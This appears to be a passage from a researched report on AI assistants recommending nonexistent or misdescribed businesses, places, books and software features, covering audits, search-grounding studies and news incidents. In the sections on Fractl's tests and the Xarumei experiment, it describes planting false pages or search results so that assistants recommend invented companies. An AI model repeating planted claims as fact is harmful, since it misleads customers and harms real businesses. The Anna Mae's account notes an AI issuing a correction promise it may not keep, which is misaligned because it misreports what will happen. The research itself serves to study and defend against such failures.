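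Closures are also easy to miss in an audit. Pitenin found these 14 by checking whether each venue was still in business. Many of them could have been counted as correct if the audit had only checked for their names in a list of places.

### Hotels, shops and other languages

Although Bali and most of the places in VOYGR's prompts are outside the United States, Pitenin asked every question in English, and VOYGR's published examples are also in English. No published audit appears to have counted invented businesses in answers to requests in another language. Language could make a difference. Pitenin cites research in which assistants recommended different restaurants when researchers reworded a request in another dialect of English or mixed in a second language. An Indonesian who asks about Ubud in Indonesian may get better answers than a tourist asking in English, because local people have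 written more about the area in Indonesian. The answers may instead be worse, because the model has learned less from Indonesian text overall.

Wang and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about cities including Beijing and Sucre. Their study does not fill this gap, because the models never had to name a place themselves.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to choose from sets of hotel profiles with randomly varied ratings, prices and other details. According to Pitenin's summary, a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points and a high price lowered it by 30. The researchers supplied every option, so the study did not test whether models invent hotels. No audit appears to have counted invented hotels in answers to open-ended requests.

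The closest evidence for shops concerns false information about real ones. Retail Focus' *Nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies* reports that Searchable, a company that sells AI-visibility tools, put more than 72,000 questions about British retailers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. About one answer in 16 was false, and one in ten answers about location gave the wrong postcode. The median location error was a little over a kilometre, so most were probably an inconvenience, but 15% of the wrong addresses were at least 20 miles away. About one in 15 of the website answers led to a dead link, a lookalike site or a different business.

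PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (2026) describes a similar audit, in which the research firm Empirank examined 182 local businesses that an OpenAI model with search had recommended. Only 1.9% of the 1,257 factual claims about them were false, but these were spread over 20 businesses, or 11%. Empirank could not confirm or refute another 38% of the claims, and accreditations were especially hard to check. The low error rate does not measure how often the model invents businesses, because Empirank started from a pool of 3,000 businesses and kept those that the model recommended. It also dropped nine recommendations whose identity it could not establish.

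### Tests through an API and answers in an app

Chen and colleagues, Pitenin and VOYGR all sent their requests through an API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. AI companies object to treating such tests as evidence about their consumer products. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, used APIs to test how chatbots handle false claims, OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently rejected the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact noted that it could not tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app.

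Direct comparisons only partly support the objection. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat interfaces and their APIs. Averaged over nine tests, the chat interfaces were 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the APIs. The gap varied greatly from test to test, and adding approximations of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the gap. On the factual recall test, however, the seven systems ranked in almost the same order either way. The researchers turned search off where they could and did not ask about local places. If their results carry over, an app is unlikely to recall restaurants much better than the API does, and any large advantage would have to come from information the app adds.

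ChatGPT is getting more information about local businesses. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT would show Yelp's reviews, ratings, photos and other details in its answers. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* announced a beta programme that lets owners claim their business and keep its details current. Both sources could reduce invented places and wrong addresses, though owners of closed restaurants have little reason to report the closure. A test that sends only a prompt to a model through an API uses neither source.

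API audits give direct evidence about the many smaller products that companies build on the same models, especially those that leave search off to save money. They are also useful for comparing models or parts of a city. They cannot measure the share of ChatGPT users who receive the name of a nonexistent restaurant, because that share also depends on what people ask. For example, Chen and colleagues weighted 320 profiles equally, though some are more common than others, and put coordinates in every request, which few diners would do.

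To estimate the risk for ordinary users, researchers would have to enter real requests into the consumer apps from many places and check whether each recommended business is open. They would also have to repeat each request, because the answers vary a lot. In Bali, when an assistant answered the same question twice, on average only 22% to 45% of the venues named in either answer appeared in both, depending on the assistant. No audit of this kind appears to exist for local businesses.

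## Why invented and false businesses still appear when the assistant can search

Search should make an assistant less likely to invent family doctors, and Ibrahim and Zaki's audit supports this. Search raised the match rate for doctors by 53 percentage points and almost closed the gap between large and small cities. Chen and colleagues found much less improvement when they made the same comparison for restaurants. Search significantly lowered the share of unmatched names in only two of their five cities. Neighbourhoods with a high share of unmatched names without search mostly had a high share with it too, and the correlation between the rates with and without search was 0.88.

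As in the comparison with newer Yelp listings, a high correlation does not rule out a general improvement. The lack of a significant fall in three cities is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared each neighbourhood with itself and tested only for a fall.

### Why the two audits disagree

Nobody has repeated either audit with the other's method, so most explanations of the disagreement are inferences. The best-supported explanation is the type of business. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, search helped far more with doctors and nursing homes than with hospitals and advisory firms. Chen and colleagues asked only about restaurants, which, like hospitals, have plenty written about them.

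That can't be the whole explanation, because search cut the share of restaurants with no match on Google Maps from 4% to 0.5% in the other audit. GPT-6 Luna, the model that Chen and colleagues tested with search, started with 24.3% of its names unmatched, so it had far more room to improve, but it improved less consistently.

The size of the area may explain some of this. Many web pages rank the best restaurants in Houston, but fewer cover each of its 88 neighbourhoods, so a search about one neighbourhood may return a citywide list. A real restaurant on that list can count as unmatched because it is more than 5 km away. The prompt may also matter, because Chen and colleagues required exactly ten names even if the search found fewer suitable restaurants, while most of Ibrahim and Zaki's questions set no number.

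The search tools also differed. Ibrahim and Zaki used the model provider's own search, which ran several times per answer. Chen and colleagues used a search-enabled version of GPT-6 Luna from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and they do not report how often it searched. Search tools can return very different results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. ChatGPT's search engine returned about 14 links per query and DeepSeek's about 5. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap even among the sources used by three Google products, Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

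A difference in model size is a possible explanation, but it has the least evidence. Ibrahim and Zaki used a mid-range model, while Chen and colleagues treat GPT-6 Luna as the successor to GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that Luna is smaller. A small model might make poorer use of the pages it retrieves, but neither audit tested this.

Chen and colleagues probably overstated how often assistants with search invent restaurants, because they checked the recommendations against databases from 2024. A live search is more likely than memory to find restaurants that opened later, and these would count as invented. Ibrahim and Zaki avoided this problem by looking up restaurants on Google Maps in 2026.

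Counting each distinct name once can also hide an improvement. In three of the five cities, the model named a significantly smaller share of the real restaurants with search. Suppose that in one neighbourhood it gave 35 real and 15 false names without search, and 21 real and 9 false names with it. The number of false names would fall by two-fifths, but the share of names that were false would stay at 30%. The number of false names must have fallen in any city where the model named fewer real restaurants and that share held steady.

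The two results are therefore compatible. Search greatly reduces invention where the assistant's memory is poor, as with doctors, and the restaurant audit probably understates the effect of search. Pitenin's audit in Bali supports this reading. The assistants in that audit searched and answered freely, and they named only one venue that was likely invented, though many other names remained unverified. A decisive test would ask the neighbourhood questions of an assistant that uses its provider's own search, let it give fewer than ten names, and check those names against current listings.

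What a model learned in training may still shape what its searches find, which could explain why the same neighbourhoods do badly with or without search. Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search* reports an AI-visibility company's study of nearly 4,000 answers to 66 questions from American buyers. The company, geoSurge, found that the models searched for familiar brands 55.7% of the time and for brands outside their top ten 17.4%. However, only 31% of the models' queries named a company, and the study did not cover restaurants.

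### When the assistant does not search

A search tool only helps if the model uses it. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models with search tools. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

Some of the variation comes from the instructions that companies give their models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched the web on 478 prompts instead of 634. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so the model matters more than the instructions. The subject also matters, since questions about travel in the donated ChatGPT conversations led to a search more often than questions about health.

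More searching does not guarantee better answers. On prompts where they had chosen to search, three of the models scored higher for factuality with search than without it, as rated by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most, scored slightly lower with search (3.29 out of 5) than without it (3.41).

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested whether models search when they need to. It used 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of them. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 questions with valid results, although it got 38 of those right. On most of the others it chose "not enough information". The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mistral Small's prompt included an instruction to search only for current information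 or obscure facts, which a coding error left out of GPT-5 mini's prompt.

Wording also influenced whether the models searched. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". The two best models scored about 0.84 on those questions and about 0.58 on the rest, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly. Similarly, Kazei found that a small model's refusals depended on a recent date in the question. A request for a family doctor in Port Ellery contains no such cue, even though the right answer changes whenever a doctor retires. No one has tested whether the missing cue makes assistants less likely to search for local businesses, and Ibrahim and Zaki's model searched several times for each answer.

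### Missing and outdated pages

A search can also miss the best local doctor because no page about that doctor exists or because the page ranks too low. The marketing agency Fractl studied this problem in *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026). It gave nine models simulated search results about five software companies, left out a sixth, real company, and asked for recommendations. The best model mentioned the missing company in 17 of 48 answers, and the worst never did. The models could list up to eight names, but on average they added fewer than one from memory.

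A small business with no page is therefore usually left out. The finding also supports the suspicion that Chen and colleagues' demand for ten names may have led models to draw on memory, since models with search results and no quota mostly stay within those results. This is still an inference, because Fractl did not test a quota.

When a page does exist, it may be out of date, which probably explains many of the closed venues in Pitenin's audit. An assistant can accurately repeat an old review and still recommend a business that has since closed. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that AI search services differ significantly in how recent their sources are, so the risk depends partly on which assistant a customer uses.

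### Businesses with similar names

A search for Dr. Priya Nair may also return pages about Dr. Priya Nayar, and nothing in the process prevents the model from confusing the two. Similar confusion led to the Munich and Wolf River lawsuits, which the defamation section covers.

A model can associate a made-up business with a trade from the spelling of its name alone. Fractl found that a model completes "SignWell offers" with electronic signature software, which SignWell does sell, and gives the same completion for SignMos, a company Fractl invented. Across 113 real companies with invented counterparts, being a real company strengthened the link between a name and the right trade about five times as much as the spelling did. The spelling effect is modest on average, but it links an unknown business to a plausible trade before the model has read anything about it.

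Assistants that search can also confuse one company with another. Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, built it a website and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it (*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, 2025). Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, mixing up Xarumei with the electronics company Xiaomi and describing it as a smartphone maker.

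Roger Montti disputes that this was a failure. In Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*, he argues that Perplexity found no sign of a real brand and sensibly treated the name as a misspelling. The guess may well have been sensible, but Perplexity presented smartphones as Xarumei's products instead of showing "did you mean Xiaomi?", as a search engine can, so the user had no chance to reject the guess.

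### Claims that the cited page does not contain

Even when a search returns the right page, a model can add details that are not on it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the full text of the pages that its overview cited.

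The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. For example, one overview said Coachella tickets were available on a site that none of its sources named. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with one another on the remaining 1.4%. The cited pages supported every claim in only 42% of the overviews.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower. The researchers did not collect social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers captured them, so a correct forecast could look unsupported. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an unsupported claim may be true and a source may itself be wrong. About half of the searches concerned sports, so the rate is at best a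 rough guide to how often an overview adds unsupported claims about a clinic.

Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the quality of an overview's sources and how accurately the overview reflected them, so better sources would not solve the problem.

Other assistants appear to do worse, although the methods differ. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and research agents. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which the sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements. In Amani and colleagues' data, at least 15% to 20% of the claims in answers that used search matched neither the cited pages nor the other search results. These claims probably came from the model's memory, and they were the least reliable. In ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with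 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

A link beside a clinic's name may confirm that the clinic exists but not that it takes new patients. An assistant can also find the right clinic through search and then add a telephone number from memory.

### An invented company among five real ones

Grounding gives the least protection when the page itself is false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a detector labelled about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. This suggests that an AI-written website would not stand out among an assistant's sources. The figure doesn't show how many of the pages were false, because AI-generated pages can be accurate and detectors make mistakes.

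Fractl's main experiment tested what happens when search results include a false company. Each model received six results, five about real competitors and one about either a small real company or an invented one, such as Vantreno or Korvath. Fractl varied the position of the small or invented company's result, its text (a bland directory entry or a glowing review) and the accompanying instructions. Each of the nine models completed 672 runs.

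When the instructions simply said the models could use the search results, six models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. All nine models recommended the small real companies in 85% to 100% of runs, so these six recommended real and invented companies at similar rates. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 listed the invented company in 56% to 65% of runs, sometimes with a caveat.

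Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, did best. Fractl found that it left the company off its list with an explicit warning in 69% of runs and listed it in the other 31%. The consumer news site ConsumerAffairs described the result more favorably, reporting that the model "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable.

Fractl greatly reduced recommendations of the invented company by telling the models to recommend only providers they were confident existed. Eight of the nine models then listed it in at most 4% of runs, but gpt-oss-120b still listed it in 78%. The newest models continued to recommend the small real companies in 96% to 100% of runs, while the mid-range models became less likely to recommend little-known real companies. A developer who adds this instruction to a cheaper model would protect customers, but the model would also recommend some real small businesses less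 often.

The glowing review, when placed last, also lifted a real company by an average of 4.1 places in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 1.9 in GPT-5.6's. Fable 5 left the company's ranking unchanged and warned that the praise came from a single source.

These percentages apply only if the search engine returns the false page, and Fractl skipped that step by writing the results itself. If a real search returned the page for 5% of relevant questions, even a model that always believed it would recommend the company only about 5% of the time. Kalicube's *Authoritas Asked 9 AI Models Who to Trust* reports that nine AI models did not recommend invented experts who had been given planted press coverage. Kalicube and Authoritas both work in search marketing, and the experiment tested people rather than products, but the contrast with Fractl's results suggests that getting a false entity into the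 search results may be the hard part.

Fractl sells tools to clients who want AI systems to recommend them, so it benefits from the conclusion that appearing in search results is decisive. It disclosed this interest, recorded its predictions in advance and published its data.

### Xarumei and its four websites

Makosiewicz planted the false material on the live web. At first, when only Xarumei's own website existed, Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the company as real, and Claude always replied that it did not exist. The two versions of ChatGPT handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly by Makosiewicz's standard.

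Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the website and published three false stories elsewhere that contradicted one another. A blog claimed that 23 master artisans worked in a city that does not exist. A supposed insider on Reddit described a workshop in Seattle. A Medium article posing as an investigation debunked parts of both stories but added a false founder in Portland.

The Medium article worked best. Gemini, AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated the founder and location it gave, and Gemini presented them as corrections to the earlier rumours. False details appeared in 37% to 39% of the answers from Gemini and Perplexity, but in less than 7% of ChatGPT's.

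Ahrefs sells a tool for tracking what AI assistants say about a brand, and Makosiewicz recommends it in the article, which concludes that the most detailed story wins even if it is false. Search Engine Journal argues that the experiment could not show this. Xarumei had no history, reviews or links, so nothing marked its website as more official than the blog. Xarumei also declined on its website to disclose its location, staff numbers and output, while the false accounts supplied them. By Montti's count, 49 of the 56 questions were leading, such as one asking for the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, and an assistant trying to answer them had only the false accounts to draw on.

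Montti is right that the experiment is weak evidence of how assistants treat an established company, and PhantomBench found the same effect of leading questions. But the experiment also shows how an assistant that searches can make a fabricated business seem real, which neither writer emphasises. ChatGPT scored well largely because it cited Xarumei's official answers, which were also fictional, 84% of the time. A customer who asked about a lawsuit would have learned that Xarumei denied facing one, and would have come away believing that the company existed. Claude was the only assistant that kept denying the company existed, apparently because it never read any of the pages, and it might say the same about a genuine new business.

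Some planted falsehoods spread less easily. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign governments. AI summaries in search engines did less well but still rejected most of them. One likely reason is that journalists have already debunked many of these stories, and an assistant can find their articles. It is unlikely to find a similar article about an invented business such as Port Ellery Premier Physicians.

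### Choosing from a list of real restaurants

Chen and colleagues almost eliminated invented names by making the model choose its ten restaurants from a list of 100 real ones, drawn at random from the database. The average share of invented names fell from 31.1% to 0.0%.

Individually, the models still never chose 41.5% of the listed businesses, although each made enough selections per neighbourhood to pick every business 32 times. All five left out the same 18.8% of businesses, compared with an expected 2.0% if each had chosen independently. Popularity explains some of this. An increase of one standard deviation in Yelp reviews was associated with 39% higher odds of selection, while the same increase in a restaurant's rating was associated with only 2%. The researchers conclude that better data can stop models from inventing businesses but not from leaving out real ones.

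The 0.0% shows only that models copy names from a list accurately, because the researchers compared the answers with the same list that the model had received. If the 2024 database included a restaurant that closed in 2025, the model could recommend it without affecting its score.

A product would also need some way to choose the 100 businesses. A random draw makes sense in an experiment, but a diner who wants Ethiopian food needs a list that includes Ethiopian restaurants. The system that makes the list determines which businesses can appear, much as a search engine does.

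### Looking up each name before showing it

A developer can instead let the model answer first and check the names afterwards. Software extracts each name and looks it up in a register or place database under the requested city. If it cannot find a name, it removes it, labels it or asks the model for a replacement. Ibrahim and Zaki's audit did the first two steps, extraction and lookup, with public files, so its results indicate how well this kind of filter would work for doctors.

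Checking a doctor's name alone would be nearly useless, because most of the doctors the open-weight model recommended share a name with a real clinician somewhere. A check on name, city and specialty would pass fewer than one in 200 of them. When the proprietary model searched, the same check would pass about 63% of its doctors, only slightly fewer than a check on name and city alone.

That still leaves more than a third of the doctors unconfirmed, and some of them are real people who work in a suburb or use another name. If the assistant removed all the unconfirmed doctors, a list of three would shrink to an average of about 1.9. It would remove an even larger share of hospitals, since nearly two-thirds of those found by search failed the audit's strict matching rule. A looser rule recovered some of them but produced too many false matches for other kinds of business. A developer has to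 balance the risk of hiding real providers against the risk of letting false ones through, and the best balance differs by type of business.

Many trades have no national register to check. To verify a bookshop or a café, the assistant would have to rely on a commercial place database, which may list closed businesses and omit new ones. Owners can also edit some listings, so a marketer could try to add a false clinic to the database the assistant checks. It is much harder to add a false entry to a medical licensing register, but this check only works if the assistant looks up the doctor and not the name of the practice.

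A cheaper option is to ask the model in a separate step whether each business exists. Models recognise far more companies than they name in recommendations. In Fractl's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 83% of companies with fewer than a thousand mentions in a large training dataset, but named only 8% of them when asked for twelve companies in their field. It also rejected 12 invented companies in all 48 attempts. In PhantomBench, however, some models accepted many invented entities as real even when asked directly. This check might be a useful first filter, but it adds no outside evidence.

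An assistant can also decline to answer more often. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tested what AI systems said about its brand. Its write-up, *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), reports that Claude gave no answer to 46% of the questions and was right in 98% of the answers it did give. The agency preferred no answer to a wrong one, but a new clinic that depends on referrals might not.

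None of these checks would catch the false claim that Dr. Nair was suspended. Dr. Nair is real, so a successful lookup might even lead the assistant to mark the whole entry as verified.

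## Reported incidents involving invented places, offers, products and people

News reports and business owners' accounts describe people who acted on false AI recommendations, whereas audits and experiments only count the false names. The table lists eight incidents from 2025 and 2026, with the source of the first-hand account where there is one. Later sections use court records to cover false accusations, fabricated court citations and company chatbots that misstate their own company's terms.

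| Incident | Date | Where the false claim appeared | Kind of error | First-hand account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", Peru | Reported September 2025 | AI travel advice, system unconfirmed | Place does not exist | A local guide |
| Weldborough Hot Springs, Tasmania | From July 2025 | AI-written article on a tour company's website | Place does not exist | A hotel owner and the tour company |
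| "Kuak Skyride" cable car | Reported July 2025 | AI-made video | Planted entity | Press reports only |
| Summer reading list, United States | May 2025 | Newspaper supplement written with AI | Books do not exist | The writer and the newspaper |
| Tablature import at Soundslice | Reported July 2025 | ChatGPT's answers | Product feature did not exist | The developer |
| Pizza deals at Stefanina's, Missouri | August 2025 | Google AI Overview | Offers do not exist | The family that owns it |
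| "Closure" of Anna Mae's, Ontario | July 2026 | Google AI Overview | Conflation | The owner |
| "Closure" of the Viridian Bookshop, Ohio | July 2026 | Google AI Overview | Open shop described as closed, cause unknown | The co-owner |

### Journeys to places that do not exist

Two tourists in Peru set out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes, but a local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard and stopped them, according to Futurism's retelling of a September 2025 BBC report. ZME Science adds that they showed him a screenshot full of vivid adjectives and had already spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road without a guide. Gongora Meza told the BBC that the canyon does not exist and that its name combines two places unrelated to the description. The false names in PhantomBench also combine pieces of real ones.

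The tourists lost some money and a day's plans. The guide, Gongora Meza, warned that travellers who follow this kind of advice can face worse, ending up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal.

It is unclear which product failed in the best-known travel incident. Many retellings blame ChatGPT, but in the guide's quoted words its name appears only in square brackets, as an example of the kind of program that invents such places. The screenshot may have shown a chatbot's reply or a web page that somebody had written with AI.

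In July 2025, the travel company Tasmania Tours published an AI-written article that recommended the Weldborough Hot Springs and showed AI-generated images of them, according to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*. The company's article listed them among the seven best hot spring experiences in Tasmania for 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. Weldborough, a small town about 110 km from Launceston, has never had any hot springs.

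In *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, Ralphs (2026) interviewed Kristy Probert, the owner of the town's hotel, for CNN. Probert got the first few calls about the springs in September. Soon she was getting about five a day, and two or three visitors a day were coming to look for the springs. "If you can find these hot springs, beers are on me," she told them. The local river is freezing, and the people who get into it are prospectors in wetsuits looking for sapphires and tin.

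At two or three visitors a day, 60 to 90 people a month would have made the trip. Probert's figures are estimates, and the rate may not have lasted long, but this incident probably involved more wasted journeys than the other travel cases combined. The calls suggest that many people checked before they travelled. The springs had no phone number, so people could check only because Weldborough has a real hotel they could call.

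The tour company's owner, Scott Hennessey, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that a contractor produced the company's marketing material. Hennessey normally reviewed each post, but this one went online while he was out of the country. He said the company needed a constant supply of new content to compete with larger firms. The company has since deleted the article. It told CNN that the online abuse and damage to its reputation had been "soul-destroying".

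A published article can mislead more people than a chatbot's answer, which usually reaches one person, but its publisher can check it first and take it down afterwards. AI assistants can also find the article in a search. An assistant that found the Tasmania Tours article could have recommended the springs and cited a real travel company. The article would then have had the same effect as a page planted on purpose, although nobody intended to deceive. It is unknown whether any of Probert's visitors heard about the springs this way.

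Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that an anonymous creator used AI to make a video about a new cable car, the "Kuak Skyride", and promoted it on social media to earn money from clicks. The video showed a reporter interviewing people in the queue, but the cable car, the crowd and the reporter did not exist. An elderly couple travelled more than 200 miles to ride the cable car. The OECD's *Elderly Couple Misled by AI-Generated Video Travels for Non-Existent Cable Car Ride* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, collects press reports of the case from early July 2025. The couple relied on the video, not on an assistant's recommendation, so the case is evidence of how far people will travel for a planted attraction but doesn't indicate how often assistants repeat one.

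### Ten books and a software feature

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which were real. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had run the same list a few days earlier, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. Most of the fake books were attributed to famous authors. The list credited Isabel Allende with the nonexistent *Tidewater*, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025). Min Jin Lee, who wrote *Pachinko*, publicly denied having written or planning to write *Nightshade Market*, according to Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For*.

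The list also credited Brit Bennett with a novel called *Hurricane Season*. Fernanda Melchor wrote a real novel with that title, so a reader who searched for the title alone would have found a book and might have been reassured that the recommendation was real.

Claude made the same kind of error when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A well-known novelist's name might trigger a similar error, but nobody has examined the system that produced the reading list, which the newspaper's statement describes only as an "AI agent".

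Several organisations could have caught the errors. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI for research and not checking the results, according to Fortune (2025). His client was King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sells ready-made sections to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* said in a statement quoted by Popverse that its circulation department licensed the section and that the paper printed it without an editorial review.

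WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* notes that a fifth of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. But the cuts probably do not explain the lapse, because each buyer had relied on the seller to check the content. A spokesman for the paper's owner said in an interview with 404 Media, quoted by Willison (2025), that the owner had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features because they came from a newspaper publisher.

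The documented consequences fell on the people who produced and sold the list. King Features dropped Buscaglia, and the *Sun-Times* apologised and did not charge subscribers for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*. A reader who went to a bookshop for *Tidewater* would have wasted some time but lost little else.

The supplement may also have included invented people, just as the cable car video had an invented reporter. PC Gamer's *A writer used AI to generate this widely circulated summer reading list* mentions fake blogs and fake books by fake authors. 404 Media describes fake books attributed to real authors, so the evidence for invented authors is weaker than for invented titles.

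In the best-documented incident, ChatGPT invented a feature of a real product. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. Its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice had never supported this format. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, explains how one of the company's developers discovered that ChatGPT was sending it customers by telling them that it did.

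Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played. He therefore saw both the failed uploads and the false answer that caused them. The evidence in the other incidents is less direct, because their witnesses mostly learned of the false claim from somebody else.

Soundslice built the missing feature instead of posting a warning on its site, and changed the text on its scanning page to mention it. The feature had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software he expected to write that year. He was pleased to add something useful but felt that the company had been forced into it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* calls this "gaslight driven development".

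ChatGPT's claim then became true, so anyone auditing its answers about Soundslice today would mark the tablature import as correct. Similarly, an invented software package becomes real once somebody registers its name.

### Offers and closures at real businesses

In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for deals they had seen in Google's AI Overviews. Eva Gannon, whose family has owned the restaurant for 25 years, described to reporters two deals that it had not offered: a second pizza for $4 and a large pizza for the price of a small one (WSB-TV, *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*).

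Some customers shouted at the staff. First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025) reported that on August 12 the family asked its Facebook followers not to use Google's AI to look for specials and said the restaurant would not honour any the AI listed. Google did not answer the station's questions. The post brought the family some sympathetic publicity, with 409 reactions and 106 comments by the count of the pizza trade magazine PMQ.

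The false pizza offers are harder to classify than the invented canyon. If the model made them up, they are fabrications attached to a real business. If it took them from another pizzeria's page, the error is conflation. The distinction would not have mattered to customers, and nobody traced the offers to a source.

In July 2026, a Google AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's, a bakery and restaurant in the village of Millbank, Ontario, would close permanently on July 31. CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’ when Google’s AI Overview mistakenly said it* (2026) reported that Google's system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois that was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that customers had started asking staff about a closure, and nobody knew why until someone sent her a screenshot of the search result on July 18.

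Google told CBC that problems can arise when the web lacks good information on a topic, according to PPC Land (2026), which relays the interviews. That explanation fits poorly here because the system had accurate material about both businesses but confused them. Herrfort said that a search for the restaurant's own website brought up nothing about a closure, and the news about the Illinois bakery was true.

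Herrfort typed a request for a correction into Google's AI search bar. The response included an apology and a promise that the information would be right from then on. PPC Land credits this exchange with resolving the problem, but a language model can generate such a promise even if nothing will change as a result. The overview may have changed because somebody at Google saw the complaint, because CBC called, or because the system produced a different answer the next time.

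The Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, had been open for less than a year when an AI Overview described it as permanently closed. The summary also gave its address as 4041 Erie Street instead of 4081, according to News 5 Cleveland. The co-owner, Chanel Bush, could only speculate about the cause. The wrong address might suggest a mix-up with another business, but it could equally be a separate mistake.

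Bush had noticed falling sales for weeks without suspecting an outside cause. Cleveland Magazine reports that in mid-July 2026 a customer came in and mentioned having stayed away a few weeks earlier because of the summary. That is good evidence of one lost visit, but the fall in sales is much weaker evidence of others, because a new bookshop can have a slow summer for many reasons and Bush had no earlier year for comparison.

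A third restaurant, Esin in Danville, California, had similar trouble in November 2026, this time with Google's Gemini assistant. Customers asked the owner, Curtis deCarion, why it was closing, and he had to arrange the correction himself, according to *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám* on the Czech news site Novinky.cz. Three such reports in five months do not establish a rising trend, since coverage of one case may lead owners and journalists to notice others.

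In all three cases the system wrongly described a real business as unavailable, the opposite of inventing one. Wang and colleagues found that models often reject real places in multiple-choice tests. Wrongly reporting that a business has closed does more harm than failing to recognise its name, because it gives the customer a reason to stop looking.

### How the accounts change as others repeat them

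Stories like these spread quickly, and most of the articles about them contain no new evidence. The coverage of Stefanina's comes largely from one local television interview. The entry on the case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, contains only First Alert 4's report. Landymore's *Local Restaurant Exhausted as Google AI Keeps Telling Customers About Daily Specials* also relies on that interview, and wrongly places the restaurant in Montana instead of Missouri.

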